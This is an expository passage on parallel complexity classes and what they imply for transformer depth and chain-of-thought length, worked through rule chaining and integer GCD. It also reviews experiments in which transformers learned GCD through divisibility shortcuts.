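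Suppose F0 is known to be true and there is a chain of 1,000 rules, "if F0, then F1", "if F1, then F2" and so on up to F1000. One processor can apply them in 1,000 steps. Giving each rule its own processor doesn't help if each processor waits until its rule's condition is known, because only one new fact is derived per round.

But this chain has a shortcut. Two neighbouring rules merge into one, such as "if F0, then F2", so ten rounds of merging cover the whole chain. When each rule has only one condition, the task is just finding a path through a graph, which is in NC.

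Merging stops working when rules have two conditions that themselves need deriving. Combining "if A and B, then C" with two-condition rules for A and B gives a rule with four conditions, and the next round can give eight. If several rules lead to the same fact, the number of merged rules also multiplies. The worst cases have many levels and many facts per level.

A network can always apply all the rules at once and repeat. Every round before the last adds at least one fact, so 1,000 rules need at most 1,000 rounds. Unless NC equals P, no looped network of polynomial size can reduce the number of rounds to a power of log n on every input. According to *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* (2026), nobody knows a parallel algorithm for circuit value problems that achieves even the much smaller saving of time that grows like n^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0. A 40-layer network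 that applies the rules once per layer can follow derivations up to 40 levels deep in a single pass. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers is enough for rule sets of every size.

Yet the total work is small. A single processor can count each rule's unmet conditions and lower the count whenever a new fact meets one. For 1,000 rules with two conditions each, this takes about 3,000 operations. A model can write one token per new fact, so its chain has at most 1,000 tokens. This P-complete task therefore needs a chain about a thousand times shorter than the edit-distance table, although edit distance is in NC.

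We can't infer from the class how reliably a model will write those steps. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, all 1,000 are right only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, this rises to 90%.

The class also doesn't describe the rule sets that people will use. We can measure their depth by running an ordinary program on a sample and counting its rounds. If nearly all derivations finish within five levels, a single pass through the network may be enough, and P-completeness hardly matters. Otherwise, a program can process 1,000 rules almost instantly. If the rules arrive as ordinary English, the network can translate them into formal rules for the program, and it can do much of this in parallel because most sentences can be translated separately.

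### Greatest common divisor

Nobody has found an NC algorithm for the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, or proved that the problem is P-complete. Euclid's method repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. For 252 and 198, the remainders are 54, 36, 18 and 0, so the answer is 18. Two numbers of 1,000 bits, or about 300 decimal digits, take about 580 divisions on average and up to about 1,440 in the worst case. Each division needs the remainder from the one before.

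The known parallel GCD methods save steps by packing about log n rounds of subtraction or division into one. With polynomially many processors, the best known time for n-bit numbers is proportional to n/log n, a bound from 1990. For 1,000 bits, that is about 100 steps, ignoring constant factors. The time also depends on how processors share memory. *A Randomized Sublinear Time Parallel GCD Algorithm for the EREW PRAM* (Sorenson, 2009) gives an algorithm for a machine on which no two processors may use the same memory cell at once. It takes time proportional to n · log log n/log n, or about 330 steps for 1,000 bits, with more than 10^18 processors. Another randomised method takes only about (log n)² steps, but it needs a number of processors that grows like e^√(n log n), which is around 10^43 for 1,000 bits.

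The GCD of two polynomials is much easier to parallelise than the GCD of two integers. *Modular composition & polynomial GCD in the border of small, shallow circuits* (2025) describes how researchers first reduced polynomial GCD to linear algebra, which gave a parallel time of (log n)², and later reached log n for most kinds of coefficients. *Constant-Depth Arithmetic Circuits for Linear Algebra Problems* (2024) names integer GCD as a standard example of a problem that theorists believe has no shallow Boolean circuit. The assumption that "GCD is in NC" is therefore correct for polynomials but unsupported for integers.

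When a problem's class is unknown, the best known algorithm is the only guide. That status can change, as it did for bipartite matching in June. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* had new results on multiplying integers and approximating edit distance but none on the GCD of integers.

With known methods, the number of rounds a looped network needs would nearly double when the number of digits doubles. For two 1,000-bit numbers, a chain of thought that writes out every remainder would contain about 88,000 digits, since there are about 580 remainders averaging about 150 digits each. That fits in a 256,000-token window, but each division is itself a long calculation, so using a tool would take far less computation. The complexity class is not enough to predict definitely whether a single pass could do the task at this size.

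Experiments on single-pass GCD have used much smaller numbers. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million, for which Euclid's method takes fewer than 30 divisions. With numbers written in base 10, the best model was right on 84.7% of random pairs. It had learned a short list of divisors, such as 2, 4, 5 and 10, rather than Euclid's method. It could test these from the last digits of the two numbers, and it gave the largest one that divided both. When the true answer was 15 it gave 5, and when it was 7 it gave 1.

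This rule explains the score. About 84.4% of random pairs have no common prime factor other than 2 and 5, and for those pairs the last few digits are almost always enough. *Int2Int* (2025), a toolkit for training transformers on integer problems, repeated the experiment in base 1,000, whose prime factors are also 2 and 5, and got 84.6%.

Model size barely affected accuracy in base 30, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5: a one-layer model with vectors of 32 numbers scored 93.3%, and a 24-layer model with vectors of 1,024 numbers scored 93.4%. Training data had a much larger effect. When Charton included as many one-digit as six-digit numbers, accuracy in base 10 rose from 84.7% to 97.6%, and the number of answers up to 100 that the model could predict correctly rose from 13 to 48.

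These results don't show whether the problem is in NC. The calculation is short for six-digit numbers, and 24 layers should be enough for most of it. A test of the class would need numbers of increasing length and a network that had learned to compute remainders at all.
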